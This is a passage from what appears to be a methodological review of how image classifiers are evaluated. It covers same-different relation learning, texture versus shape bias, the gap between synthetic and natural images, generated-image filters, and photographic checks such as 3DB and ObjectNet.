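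Putting the two objects in separate channels, which had made the task easy in Kim and colleagues' experiments, did not fully solve it either. ResNets with separate channels did much better than ordinary ResNets on connected squares but still did poorly on the bent lines and scrambled polygons.

Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks cannot learn the relation. Their tests support this for networks pretrained on ImageNet or on a collection of sketches, the only kinds of pretraining they tried.

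#### Networks trained on pictures and captions

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also varied the pretraining, starting each network from random weights, from ImageNet training or from CLIP's training on captioned pictures.

They trained each network further on 6,400 pictures of one kind, then tested it on all four kinds: random closed outlines ("squiggles") like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographed objects cut out and placed on a white background. The test objects were always new. The table gives the CLIP networks' median accuracy, in percent, over five training runs.

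| Network and training pictures | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| ViT-B/16, photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50, photographed objects | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |

After training on squiggles, the CLIP transformer was right on nearly all the unfamiliar kinds of picture. After training on photographed objects, it was perfect on new objects of that kind but no better than guessing on squiggles. Someone who had trained it only on the more realistic pictures would have concluded that it could not learn the relation. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that objects are easier to compare by colour and texture, so the network learns to compare shapes only when those cues are missing.

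The squiggle result depended somewhat on chance. One of the five training runs did much worse than the others on unfamiliar pictures.

Identical objects matched pixel for pixel in all these pictures. Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether the transformer needed exact matches by rendering 1,024 pictures of pairs of 3D objects on a table, each object turned by a random amount. Without further training, the CLIP transformers had median accuracies of 80% to 90%, depending on which pictures they had been trained on. The CLIP ResNets and the networks without CLIP training did not transfer consistently to these pictures.

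They also tested the squiggle-trained transformer on Puebla and Bowers' drawings. It was perfect or nearly perfect on most of the nine new kinds in the original study, but mainly failed on bent lines and arrows. The "different" shapes in the bent-line pictures are mirror images of each other, and the transformer classified every pair as the same. In a follow-up test where "different" meant a mirror image of the same object, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographed objects. The transformer had apparently learnt to ignore mirror reversal, perhaps because training programs often flip photographs to add variety. Whether this is a failure depends on whether a mirror image should count as the same shape.

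The four later kinds of drawing remained difficult. The transformer classified nearly all pairs as "same", including rectangles of slightly different sizes. Tartaglini and colleagues think that it classifies two objects as the same when their similarity passes a threshold suited to squiggles. Such tolerance would help with 3D objects seen from different angles, but would make the transformer miss small differences between rectangles. On connected circles, classifying almost every pair as "same" gives an accuracy of about 50%, yet the AUC was well above 0.5 because identical pairs tended to get higher scores. Judging by accuracy alone, the transformer would have seemed unable to tell identical pairs from different ones.

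#### Which claims survived

Later results agree with the measurement by Kim and colleagues. Tartaglini and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on squiggles did no better than guessing. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* reports that convolutional networks learn spatial relations much more easily than sameness. It also finds different patterns of brain activity when people do the two tasks, which its authors interpret as a sign of feedback processes. People may use feedback for these tasks, but that does not mean a network needs it.

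The broader claim about feedforward networks did not hold, and nine networks with at most six convolutional layers were weak evidence for it. The team's own SVRT results were a reason for caution, since the deeper networks did clearly better on sameness. On the square patterns, however, larger networks were less likely to learn the task at all, so the team had some reason to doubt that size would help.

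The results of Puebla and Bowers also held up when Tartaglini and colleagues retested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. But Puebla and Bowers's conclusion about convolutional networks in general now looks too broad, since the squiggle-trained CLIP ResNet-50 reached 82% to 87% on unfamiliar kinds of picture. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) challenges that conclusion more directly. It argues that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. If so, the usual training method is partly responsible for the failures.

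Some of the researchers gave their views in *Same or Different?* (Nautilus, 2021), before the CLIP results. Puebla thought it very unlikely that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that the tested networks did not generalise but warned against saying that such networks could never learn the concept, which looks like the better judgement in hindsight. Ricci said the real obstacle was learning from a few examples and new objects. That is still a concern, because infants need fewer than ten examples, according to Tartaglini and colleagues, whose best network was trained on 6,400 in addition to CLIP's 400 million pictures. Funke and colleagues would reply that people also come to the task with years of visual experience.

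Serre, the senior author of the 2018 work, joined Tartaglini and others in a 2024 study of how vision transformers do the task. They reported that the transformers compare whole objects directly in their early layers, no matter how far apart the objects are.

### Recognising objects by texture or by shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on an object's surface than on its outline. The test uses pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin, in which the two disagree. If the network answers "cat", it has followed the shape, and if it answers "elephant", it has followed the texture. The usual score leaves out all other answers:

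*shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)*

Suppose a network gives 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 40 other answers to 100 pictures. Its shape share is 15/60, or 25%, so it counts as strongly biased towards texture.

The original claim that networks favour texture concerned networks trained on ImageNet, though people often take it to mean that convolution itself causes the preference. According to the paper's subtitle, increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, which assumes that training can change the bias. Brendel and Bethge worked on both this paper and the one by Funke and colleagues, which says that networks can do well on ImageNet using either shape or texture. The Funke paper describes repainting the training photographs in the style of other images as one way to change the balance.

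#### Transformers

Tuli and colleagues reported in 2021 that vision transformers are consistently more biased towards shape than convolutional networks. Tartaglini and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the sameness task. They trained ViT-B/16 from scratch on coloured, textured shapes, then showed it pairs that matched in only some respects. It answered "same" for 86% of pairs that shared only their colour and 15% of pairs that shared only their shape. ResNet-50 trained from scratch showed no bias towards colour or texture.

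The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks and different training, but they mean that a preference for shape is not a fixed property of transformers.

#### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the original finding of texture bias. They suppress shape, texture or colour and test how well people and networks recognise objects without it, whereas the original method made shape and texture conflict. They conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, meaning small parts of an object's form. ConvNeXt, vision transformers and modern training methods substantially reduce this reliance.

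They also found that networks for ordinary computer vision relied most on shape and those for medical images on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images relied more strongly on texture. These differences are further evidence against a preference built into convolution, although the evidence would be stronger if the networks had the same architectures across fields.

#### Why the methods can disagree about one network

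A picture with conflicting cues reveals which cue wins. Removing a cue reveals whether the network can manage without it. A simple example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label, with an object's shape contributing 2 points and its texture 3:

| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
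| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its shape removed | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat shape with elephant texture | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

When shape and texture conflict, this network always follows texture, so its shape share is zero. Yet removing the texture does not reduce its accuracy. Researchers could therefore measure the network correctly and call it either completely biased towards texture or not dependent on texture, depending on which test they used.

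The CLIP transformer tested by Tartaglini and colleagues behaved similarly. After training on coloured, textured shapes, it was still almost perfect on plain grey shapes, so it didn't need colour or texture. The table shows the percentage of pairs with conflicting cues that it called "same" after two kinds of training.

| What the two objects shared | Trained on coloured, textured shapes | Trained on plain grey shapes |
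|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture, but not shape | 89 | 2 |
| Colour and shape, but not texture | 41 | 47 |
| Texture and shape, but not colour | 9 | 24 |
| Shape only | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

A match in colour and texture usually outweighed a difference in shape after training on the coloured set, but almost never after training on the grey one. Objects in the coloured set matched in every respect or in none, so the test measured a preference between conflicting cues that the training had not specified.

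Each method also has weaknesses. A picture with conflicting cues has no single right answer, and the shape share does not show how often the network gives neither answer. Repainting a cat with elephant skin can also spoil the small details of its outline. A network that relies on local shape might then miss the cat and answer "elephant", which could explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Removing a cue can make a picture look unfamiliar, which may account for part of a fall in accuracy. It is also hard to remove texture without removing some fine detail of the shape.

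The 2025 experiment tested a different question from the 2019 one, so its results are not a failed replication. A network can follow texture when the cues conflict without depending on texture in ordinary photographs. The claim that convolution inherently favours texture looks too broad given both sets of evidence. Researchers could determine how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the method by running both tests on the same networks and categories, and reporting the shape, texture and other answers separately.

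#### A difference that depended on who chose the pictures

Funke and colleagues describe a clearer case of a finding that depended on one way of measuring. Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs, or lowered their resolution, until people could only just recognise the object. A further small reduction lowered the share of people who succeeded by 0.71 on average, but lowered the performance of computer-vision programs by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the programs lack.

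The original crops were chosen at the point where people begin to fail, but a network may begin to fail at a different point. Funke and colleagues repeated the search on nine of the ten original images, choosing crops that BagNet-33, a network that looks only at small patches, could barely recognise. Reducing these crops one step further lowered its probability for the correct label by 0.99, compared with a drop of 0.14 on the original crops. BagNet-33 therefore has a sharp limit of its own, so the small drop on the original crops does not show that networks lack one. The two studies measured recognition differently, since one counted people and the other used a network's probabilities, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

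## Is the perturbation or the artificial image to blame?

A rendered image of an upside-down bus differs from a photograph of an ordinary bus because the bus is upside down and the image is rendered. If a network misclassifies the bus, the cause could be either difference alone or only the two together. To find out, researchers measure how much accuracy the network loses on artificial images without the perturbation, and whether the perturbation reduces accuracy more in artificial images than in photographs.

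### Errors that come from the image itself

The domain gap is the difference in a network's accuracy between synthetic and natural images of the same content. It has many possible causes. A 3D model may have a smooth, even surface where a real bus has dirt, reflections and advertisements. The renderer may light the object from an odd direction and leave out its shadow. An object on a plain grey background lacks the road and kerb that usually help a network recognise a bus. An image generator may draw a bicycle with three wheels or omit the bicycle.

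Objects in artificial images can also be the wrong size relative to each other. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) tested models that handle both images and text. They gave each model two pictures and a list of objects, and asked which objects appeared in both pictures. The team photographed about 45% of the 10,500 examples and rendered the rest in Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. The rendered examples were generally harder, which the team suggests was due to unusual backgrounds, such as green marble and aluminium, and unusual sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

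These reasons concern what the scenes contain as much as how artificial they look. The team photographed its objects against simple backgrounds, so the two halves of the test differ in content, and the difference between them does not measure the domain gap alone. A second set, with 8 to 16 objects per scene, is even harder to interpret. No model got more than about 1% of it right, but every scene was rendered, so the effect of crowding cannot be separated from that of rendering.

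The gap also depends on how researchers make the images. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet categories. Before any perturbation, ResNet-50 classified 68% of the pictures correctly when the prompt was "a picture of a" followed by the category, and 74% after the team used ImageNet photographs to tune how the generator represented each category.

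### Why a good score in the reference condition is not enough

We can blame the pose for a network's errors only if the network scores well in the reference condition, as Inception-v3 did on ordinary views of the 3D models. But accuracy doesn't measure how narrowly the network got those images right.

Suppose a network labels an image "bus" when the evidence adds up to at least 5 points. In a photograph of an upright bus, shape supplies 6 points and surface detail supplies 4. In a render, shape still supplies 6, but surface detail supplies only 1. Turning the bus over removes 4 points of shape evidence in both images.

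| | Upright | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10 points, right | 6 points, right |
| Render | 7 points, right | 3 points, wrong |

The network recognizes the overturned bus in the photograph but not in the render, so the pose alone does not explain the error. A check on the upright renders misses this and leads us to blame the pose, because the network recognizes the upright bus in both kinds of image. The margins would have revealed the problem, since the upright render was only 2 points above the threshold and the upright photograph was 5 above it. Comparing margins as well as accuracy in the reference condition can therefore reveal a weakness that has not yet caused any errors.

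#### Crests that the networks knew only from a drawing program

A high score on synthetic images can also mean that the network has learnt how one program draws. In *KamonBench*, Sproat and Peluchetti (2026) trained networks to describe Japanese family crests. Each crest has a motif, such as a crab, which may sit inside a frame or appear in an arrangement, such as three stacked copies. A program combined these parts into 20,000 crests, 16,000 of them for training.

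They then tested the networks on 114 real crests, 86 from printed directories of samurai from the Edo period and 28 from Wikimedia. These crests had 49 different descriptions, and they drew a synthetic crest for each one. They weighted the results so that each description had the same weight in both sets. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right frame, arrangement and motif.

| Network | Matched synthetic crests (%) | Real crests (%) |
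|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 93.9 | 0 |
| VGG, with learned masks | 94.7 | 0 |
| VGG, without masks | 86.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.5 | 0 |

VGG is an older convolutional network, and Qwen3-VL-4B is an openly available model for images and text that the researchers trained further on the crests. Unfamiliar parts do not explain the collapse, because 111 of the real crests contained only parts that had occurred in training, and the results on those were just as bad. Colours alone do not explain it either, because converting the real crests to black on white helped the vision transformer with only two of them.

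Sproat and Peluchetti attribute the problem to differences in drawing quality and expect people to be much less affected, though they did not test people on the real crests. The real crests are prints and drawings, so the gap is between two kinds of artwork rather than between synthetic and natural images. It is also an extreme case, because the networks had learnt the task from the synthetic crests. For a classifier trained on photographs, the synthetic image is the unfamiliar one. The result is most relevant to studies that train a network further on renders and then use its high accuracy on new renders as the reference condition.

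### The difference of differences

To find out whether the perturbation and the artificial image make each other worse, researchers need four accuracies. They test the same network on photographs and renders, each before and after the perturbation. Suppose the results for upright and overturned objects are:

| | Reference condition | After perturbation | Paired effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
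| Photographs | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Renders | 80% | 45% | 35 |
| Domain gap (points) | 10 | 35 | |

If the two causes simply added up, turning the objects over would cost 10 points in renders too, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. It actually falls to 45%. The other 25 of the 35 points lost come from the perturbation and the artificial image acting together, which statisticians call an interaction. The calculation is a difference of differences:

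*difference of differences = paired effect in renders − paired effect in photographs*

Subtracting the domain gaps gives the same answer, 35 − 10 = 25. The network in this example does have a weakness on overturned objects, since it also loses 10 points on photographs. But a study that used only renders would have reported a weakness more than three times as large.

The calculation works only if both rows use the same objects and the same perturbation. Abbas and Deny's results on renders and filmed objects do not meet this condition, so subtracting one drop from the other would not show how much of the loss came from rendering.

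#### High and low starting points

The answer also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose accuracy falls from 98% to 96% in photographs and from 80% to 67% in renders. The drop is 11 points larger in renders, which looks like an interaction. But the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, fall from 49 to 24 in photographs and from about 4 to 2 in renders, so the perturbation roughly halves the odds in both. The proportion of correct predictions conserved would still differ, at about 98% in photographs and 84% in renders if the network gained no new correct answers. No single scale is the right one, so a study should report all four accuracies. In the earlier example, the conclusion is the same on each scale, because the odds also fall by different factors, about 2.3 in photographs and 4.9 in renders.

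The calculation is meaningless when the starting accuracy is very low. If someone turned the real crests upside down, the vision transformer's accuracy could not fall below zero, so the paired effect would be zero however much the rotation mattered. Any accuracy it lost on the synthetic crests would then count as an interaction. A similar limit may explain why Ross and colleagues found smaller differences between photographs and renders for models that did badly overall. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, was right on only 35% of the examples, and weaker models had less accuracy to lose.

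#### When photographs are harder

The difference of differences can also be negative. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that includes pictures of ten kinds of object in bad weather. They tested it on generated pictures of the same kinds of object with increasing snow, rain or fog. Accuracy stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 on the generator's scale and began to drop at 2.0. Fog lowered it the most, but it remained higher than on the real photographs of bad weather.

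Testing on the generated pictures alone would have underestimated the errors in real fog. However, the team points out that the bad-weather photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise, which may explain part of the drop in performance. Photographs, like generated pictures, can therefore introduce unwanted changes.

### Generated images that no longer show the object

An image generator can remove the object it was meant to perturb, which a renderer rarely does. For example, a prompt for a bus in heavy snow may produce an image of only snow. The classifier is then wrongly marked as failing because it did not recognize a bus.

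Dünkel and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale. They trained an adjustable add-on to the generator for each category and each of 14 kinds of change, such as heavy snow, fog, cartoon style and tattoo style. Raising the add-on's strength changes the picture gradually, but raising it too far can destroy the object. Their final benchmark has 192,168 images, far too many for a person to check one by one.

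They built an automatic filter from four measurements. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with a caption, which names only the category in one case and both the category and the change in the other. The other two compare the picture with the version before the change, one using image features from CLIP and the other using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They set each measurement's threshold to catch more than 90% of the pictures in which people could no longer see the right object. The filter discards a picture if at least two of the four measurements flag it.

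On human-labelled pictures, the filter caught 88% of those that had lost their object and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier method that used only CLIP and captions caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%. Many of the wrongly discarded pictures are hard but valid, so removing them makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Keeping pictures that have lost their object has the opposite effect.

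A made-up example shows how large these errors can be. Suppose 1,000 generated pictures include 200 without a bus, and a classifier correctly names 640 of the other 800, or 80%. If all 200 pictures without a bus are scored as errors, its accuracy without a filter is 64%. The earlier filter would leave 20 pictures without a bus and 512 with one. If the pictures with a bus that it discarded included all 160 that the classifier got wrong, accuracy would rise to 96%. With the new filter, the same worst case gives 88%.

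ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy with the new filter as it did on the pictures that people had checked. In a separate study, human viewers found that about 1% of the pictures in the final benchmark did not show the right object. The team did not use networks trained on ImageNet in the filter, because it planned to test ImageNet classifiers. By the same reasoning, this filter would be a poor choice for testing CLIP, because it removes pictures that CLIP matches poorly with the category.

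Some failures are hard to interpret even when the object is clearly visible. Many classifiers failed abruptly once the cartoon style reached a strength of 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that they may have answered "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. That answer would be wrong according to the label but not unreasonable. The researchers also warn that the generator can change more than was requested, so they cannot attribute every failure to the snow or the style.

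### A harmless edit of the same size

Editing an image can lower accuracy even if the intended change does no harm. Suppose researchers paste a label with the word "pizza" onto photographs of clocks, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The label also covers part of the clock. If a blank label of the same size in the same place lowers accuracy to 82%, then 8 of the 30 points come from adding a label and 22 from the word.

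If researchers cut out an object, turn it and paste it back, a suitable control is to cut it out and paste it back without turning it, which leaves similar traces at the edges. For a generated image, they can use the generator to make an edit that changes about as much of the picture but should not affect recognition. The control must not make the object harder for people to recognize either, so it needs the same check with human viewers as the perturbation.

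Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, used a closely related control for a different kind of task. They studied ten networks that, like CLIP, score how well a picture matches a caption. To test whether a network could tell "on" from "under", they gave it a photograph, an upside-down copy and the correct caption, and compared the two scores. One version of CLIP scored the original higher 68.9% of the time, but it also did so 66.0% of the time when the caption stated the opposite relation. Almost all of its apparent success was therefore due to a bias toward upright photographs.

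The left-right test compared photographs with their mirror images. Another network, SigLIP2-so400m, chose the original only 35.0% of the time, both with the correct caption and with the opposite one. Its low score therefore came from a preference for the mirrored pictures, not from having learnt left and right the wrong way round. After correction for such preferences, none of the ten networks could match left and right to captions better than chance.

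### Is the effect present in each kind of picture?

Each network summarises a picture as a list of numbers, which it compares with a similar list for the caption. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also fitted a linear rule to predict from the picture's numbers which of two objects was on the left, and tested it on pictures not used in the fitting.

They did this separately for several families of pictures. Some were photographs of a small object on either side of a piece of furniture. Others were composites, made by pasting two cut-out objects onto a plain background and then swapping their positions. A family qualified for a transfer test only if a rule fitted on it was more than 60% accurate on new pictures from the same family, where guessing would give 50%.

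| Family of pictures | What the rule had to tell | Accuracy across the ten networks (%) | Networks that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, object moved to the other side | Left or right | 76.7–99.0 | 10 |
| The same photographs and their mirror images | Left or right | 78.6–98.5 | 10 |
| Composites, objects exchanged | Left or right | 46.3–58.7 | 0 |
| Composites and their mirror images | Left or right | 48.0–56.2 | 0 |
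| Composites | Side by side, or one above the other | 99.8–100 | 10 |

Rules fitted on left and right in the composites averaged 49.8% accuracy on the photographs. The table shows that these rules did not work on new composites either, so their failure on the photographs is not evidence that networks represent left and right differently in artificial and natural images. Rules fitted on either family of photographs did work on new images from the same family, and they transferred to the other family with an accuracy of 61.7% to 98.1%.

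The same requirement makes sense for overturned buses. The researcher first has to show a paired effect in the family of images where the failure supposedly exists, on scenes that were not used to find it. If turning the bus over has no measurable effect in one renderer's pictures, finding no effect in another's is not a failure to transfer.

#### Photographic backgrounds behind the same objects

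The plain background might explain why left and right were so hard to read from the composites. To test this, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou took 207 of their 300 sets of composites and replaced the flat grey with a blurred copy of the photograph one of the objects came from. They kept the objects, their sizes and their positions the same, and compared the results with those for the same 207 sets on grey.

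| What the rule had to tell | Grey background (%) | Photographic background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42.0–62.8 | 42.5–59.4 |
| Side by side, or one above the other | 99.5–100 | 88.2–99.0 |

The more natural background did not improve performance on left and right, so the empty background did not cause that failure. It did make the other task harder. The almost perfect scores on that task had therefore depended partly on the plain grey background, which shows that an artificial background can hide a weakness as well as create one.

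The content of the scenes better explains the gap between photographs and composites. In the photographs, the furniture stayed in the middle and only the small object moved. Its position alone gave the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs that the researchers could check, so the network's summary did not have to record which object was where. In the composites, both positions were always occupied, and only which objects occupied them changed. Results on more cluttered photographs from another collection support this explanation. Rules for left and right scored only 47.2% to 52.8% on those photographs, about the same as on the composites.

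### Several renderers and several factors

Using a blurred photograph as the background leaves the rest of the rendered image unchanged. To check whether the renderer's other quirks matter, researchers can repeat the test with a second renderer that handles light and materials differently, or with an image generator, which makes different kinds of mistakes. If the paired effect is similar in all of them, it probably isn't caused by one program's quirks. This is still weaker evidence than a test on photographs, because two renderers may use the same 3D models and leave out the dirt and clutter of real scenes.

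Changing one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions between factors. A full design tests every combination, but five factors with two settings each already give 32 combinations per object. Sarkar proposes fractional designs, which test a carefully chosen subset. These require fewer tests, but researchers can mistake an interaction for the effect of another factor.

For example, suppose that accuracy depends on pose and background in the same way as it depended on pose and image source in the earlier table, and that the lighting has no effect at all. A full design would need eight combinations. The following half of them is balanced, because each setting appears twice:

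| Pose | Background | Light | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Photographic | Harsh | 90% |
| Rotated | Photographic | Soft | 80% |
| Upright | Plain | Soft | 80% |
| Rotated | Plain | Harsh | 45% |

The loss in accuracy comes entirely from the interaction between rotation and the plain background, even though average accuracy is 12.5 points lower in harsh light (67.5%) than in soft light (80%). Testing the four missing combinations would reveal this interaction.

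Sarkar suggests that eight combinations are enough to estimate the effects of five factors separately, but this is true only if interactions between factors are negligible. Any balanced design with eight combinations mixes some of these effects with interactions between pairs of factors. Sixteen well-chosen combinations separate the individual effects from the pairwise interactions, and the pairwise interactions from each other, if interactions among three or more factors are small.

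#### What the designed experiments found

Sarkar's own experiments used large balanced sets of pictures to look for faults that he had planted in the training data. In one, a network learnt to name simple drawn shapes from 30,000 pictures. In these pictures, a shape's horizontal position always gave away its name, and only a few of the 40 possible orientations occurred. He then calculated for each factor:

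*F = variation in error between the factor's settings / variation in error within each setting*

A large *F* means that the network's error depends strongly on that factor. On 5,000 balanced pictures, *F* was 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, both statistically significant. The method therefore detected both planted faults, but it also gave a significant *F* of 5.8 for size, where he had planted none. Adding pictures aimed at the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, while adding the same number of randomly chosen balanced pictures raised it to 82.4%. The analysis therefore helped explain the errors but was not needed to reduce them.

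Another experiment shows how much an unfamiliar artificial background can matter. A network learnt to outline objects in 500 artificial scenes that varied only in the objects' material. When Sarkar varied all six factors, background complexity had the largest *F*, at 89.8, followed by light strength at 10.3. Further training on targeted scenes, with a penalty for reacting to irrelevant changes, reduced the *F* for background complexity to 9.8 but raised the *F* for camera angle from 2.2 to 134.5.

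Sarkar interprets this as sensitivity moving from one factor to another. However, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines had improved from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Since *F* is a ratio, it can be very large even when few errors remain, if most of them occur at one camera angle. Reporting the accuracy at each setting alongside *F* would show whether the network had become worse at some angles.

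These experiments analysed each factor separately, which averages over any interaction. In the example with photographs and renders, the perturbation causes a 10-point loss in photographs and a 35-point loss in renders, so the average effect of 22.5 points describes neither. Sarkar acknowledges that interactions may need a fuller analysis. His pictures were also all synthetic, so the experiments could not test the effect of the artificial look. Testing it would require adding image source as a factor, with photographs as one of its settings, and estimating its interaction with the perturbation.

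## How can the same failure be tested in photographs?

To find out whether a network that fails on rendered overturned buses also fails on real ones, researchers need photographs that show the same change. They can re-create the rendered scenes with real objects, ask people to photograph objects under prescribed changes, or label the relevant factor, such as the angle of the bus, in existing photographs. More control makes it easier to tell what caused an error, but also makes the photographs less like the ones people ordinarily take.

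| Route | What the researchers control | How natural the photographs are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creating rendered scenes | The object, its pose, the room, the light and the camera | Least natural, because everything is staged | It takes a lot of work, so there are few scenes |
| Prescribing changes | The change, but not the homes, objects or cameras | Real homes, but posed objects | Other differences can come in with the change |
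| Labelling existing photographs | Nothing | Most natural | Extreme cases are rare and differ in other ways too |

### Re-creating rendered scenes with real objects

*3DB*, the 2021 paper on a rendering tool, checked its renders in this way. The team set up a studio and built a 3D model that copied its shape, materials and lighting. Some objects came from a collection with ready-made 3D models, and the team bought and scanned the others. The network was a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

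The researchers first rendered each object in many positions and orientations in the virtual studio. For each object, they then chose five scenes that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, and recreated them in the real studio. A phone app laid a faint copy of the render over the camera's view so that the photographer could line up the object.

In 85% of the scenes, ResNet-18 was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Because it got exactly half of the chosen renders right, the agreement expected by chance was 50%, whatever its accuracy on the photographs. The error consistency *κ* is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

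The 85% agreement between renders and photographs isn't enough to work out how many failures carried over, because a disagreement can go either way. Out of every 100 scenes, ResNet-18 got 50 wrong as renders, and 15 gave a different result as photographs. If all 15 were failures that disappeared, 35 of the 50 failures (70%) carried over. If none were, all 50 carried over, and another 15 scenes that had been right as renders went wrong as photographs. In both cases, accuracy on the photographs was 70 percentage points higher for scenes the network had got right as renders than for those it had got wrong, so an object's position and orientation mattered a great deal in photographs too. However, the 70 points don't measure the effect of turning the same object over, because the developers chose the scenes based on the network's answers.

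#### Which objects disagreed

Agreement was lower for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The scanning method cannot capture how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. The developers adjusted the surfaces by hand and suggest that more careful adjustment might raise agreement. Until someone tests this, failures on rendered metallic objects are weaker evidence about their real counterparts than failures on the other rendered objects.

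Some of the disagreement between render and photograph may come from small differences in the object's position rather than from rendering. If the network only just recognises an object, placing it a centimetre to the left could change the answer. Researchers could check this by photographing each scene twice, taking the object away and putting it back between shots. The agreement between the two photographs would be a practical upper limit for the agreement between render and photograph.

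Using the same object in both pictures also avoids mistaking a difference between objects for a domain gap, which is easy to do with benchmark photographs. The 2021 version of *3DB* reports that, in simple views on a white background, ResNet-18 recognised the rendered mug in only 13.4% of pictures and the rendered bowl in 17.5%. On ImageNet's photographs of mugs and bowls, it scored 42% and 84%. Despite these large differences, the mug and the bowl were among the objects for which results on renders and photographs agreed more reliably in the studio. This particular mug and bowl may be hard to recognise even in photographs, and the white background may also have lowered the scores on the renders.

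#### How far the result reaches

The developers conclude that their tool's findings predict how networks behave in the physical world. The experiment supports this for the position and orientation of single objects, with one network in one room. Rendering also revealed weaknesses that they did not test with a camera. For example, when they filled the virtual mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, the network gave the same answer for every mixture in only 20.7% of viewpoints. This would be easy to check with a real mug. They also covered objects such as a teapot and a helmet in animal-skin patterns, which lowered accuracy by 90% to 95% on pictures that the network had previously got right. Testing this with real objects would take more work.

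### Photographing objects under prescribed changes

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph everyday objects in people's homes rather than in a studio. They told the workers which kind of object to use and randomly chose its rotation, the background and the viewpoint. The test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

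On those 113 categories, six networks, ranging from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L from 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both sets of photographs, but the gap remained large.

In photographs found online, an overturned chair may well come with a messy room or a rubbish heap. ObjectNet's main advantage over these photographs is that its random instructions made rotation independent of background and viewpoint. Comparing upright and overturned chairs within ObjectNet would therefore isolate rotation fairly well.

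The drop of 40 to 45 points comes from a different comparison, between ObjectNet and ImageNet, which differ in more than the three prescribed factors. The workers photographed their own possessions in their own rooms and with their own phones, with whatever else happened to be in view. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to removing ImageNet's biases in rotation, background and viewpoint, but the comparison measures the combined effect of all the differences. Some of these differences should have made ObjectNet easier, since its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed.

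ObjectNet also has a safeguard against training on its test photographs, which matters more for newer models because they learn from vast numbers of pictures collected online. Barbu and colleagues forbade training on the photographs and put a red border one pixel wide around each, which testers have to remove. Anyone who finds a picture with this border in a training set knows that it came from ObjectNet.

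#### What cropping revealed

In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) suspected that networks were failing on ObjectNet partly because of the other objects in its photographs. ImageNet's photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet's usually show several. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the categories the two datasets share, and gave networks only the contents of the box.

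Accuracy on the cropped photographs was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues published for whole photographs. When Borji also ran the whole photographs through his own code, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. His scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not also show the networks slightly altered copies of each picture. The larger estimate better measures the effect of cropping because the same code produced both scores. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

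A substantial part of the drop therefore had a cause that was not in the instructions. A photograph of a teapot lying on its side on a kitchen counter, for example, may also show a kettle and a toaster. A classifier that answers "toaster" is marked wrong because the label is "teapot", even though there is a toaster in the picture. A second cause like this can arise whenever researchers prescribe one change and compare the results with photographs that other people took for other reasons. They could expose it by asking each worker for a second photograph with the teapot upright in the same place, because the kettle and the toaster would be in both.

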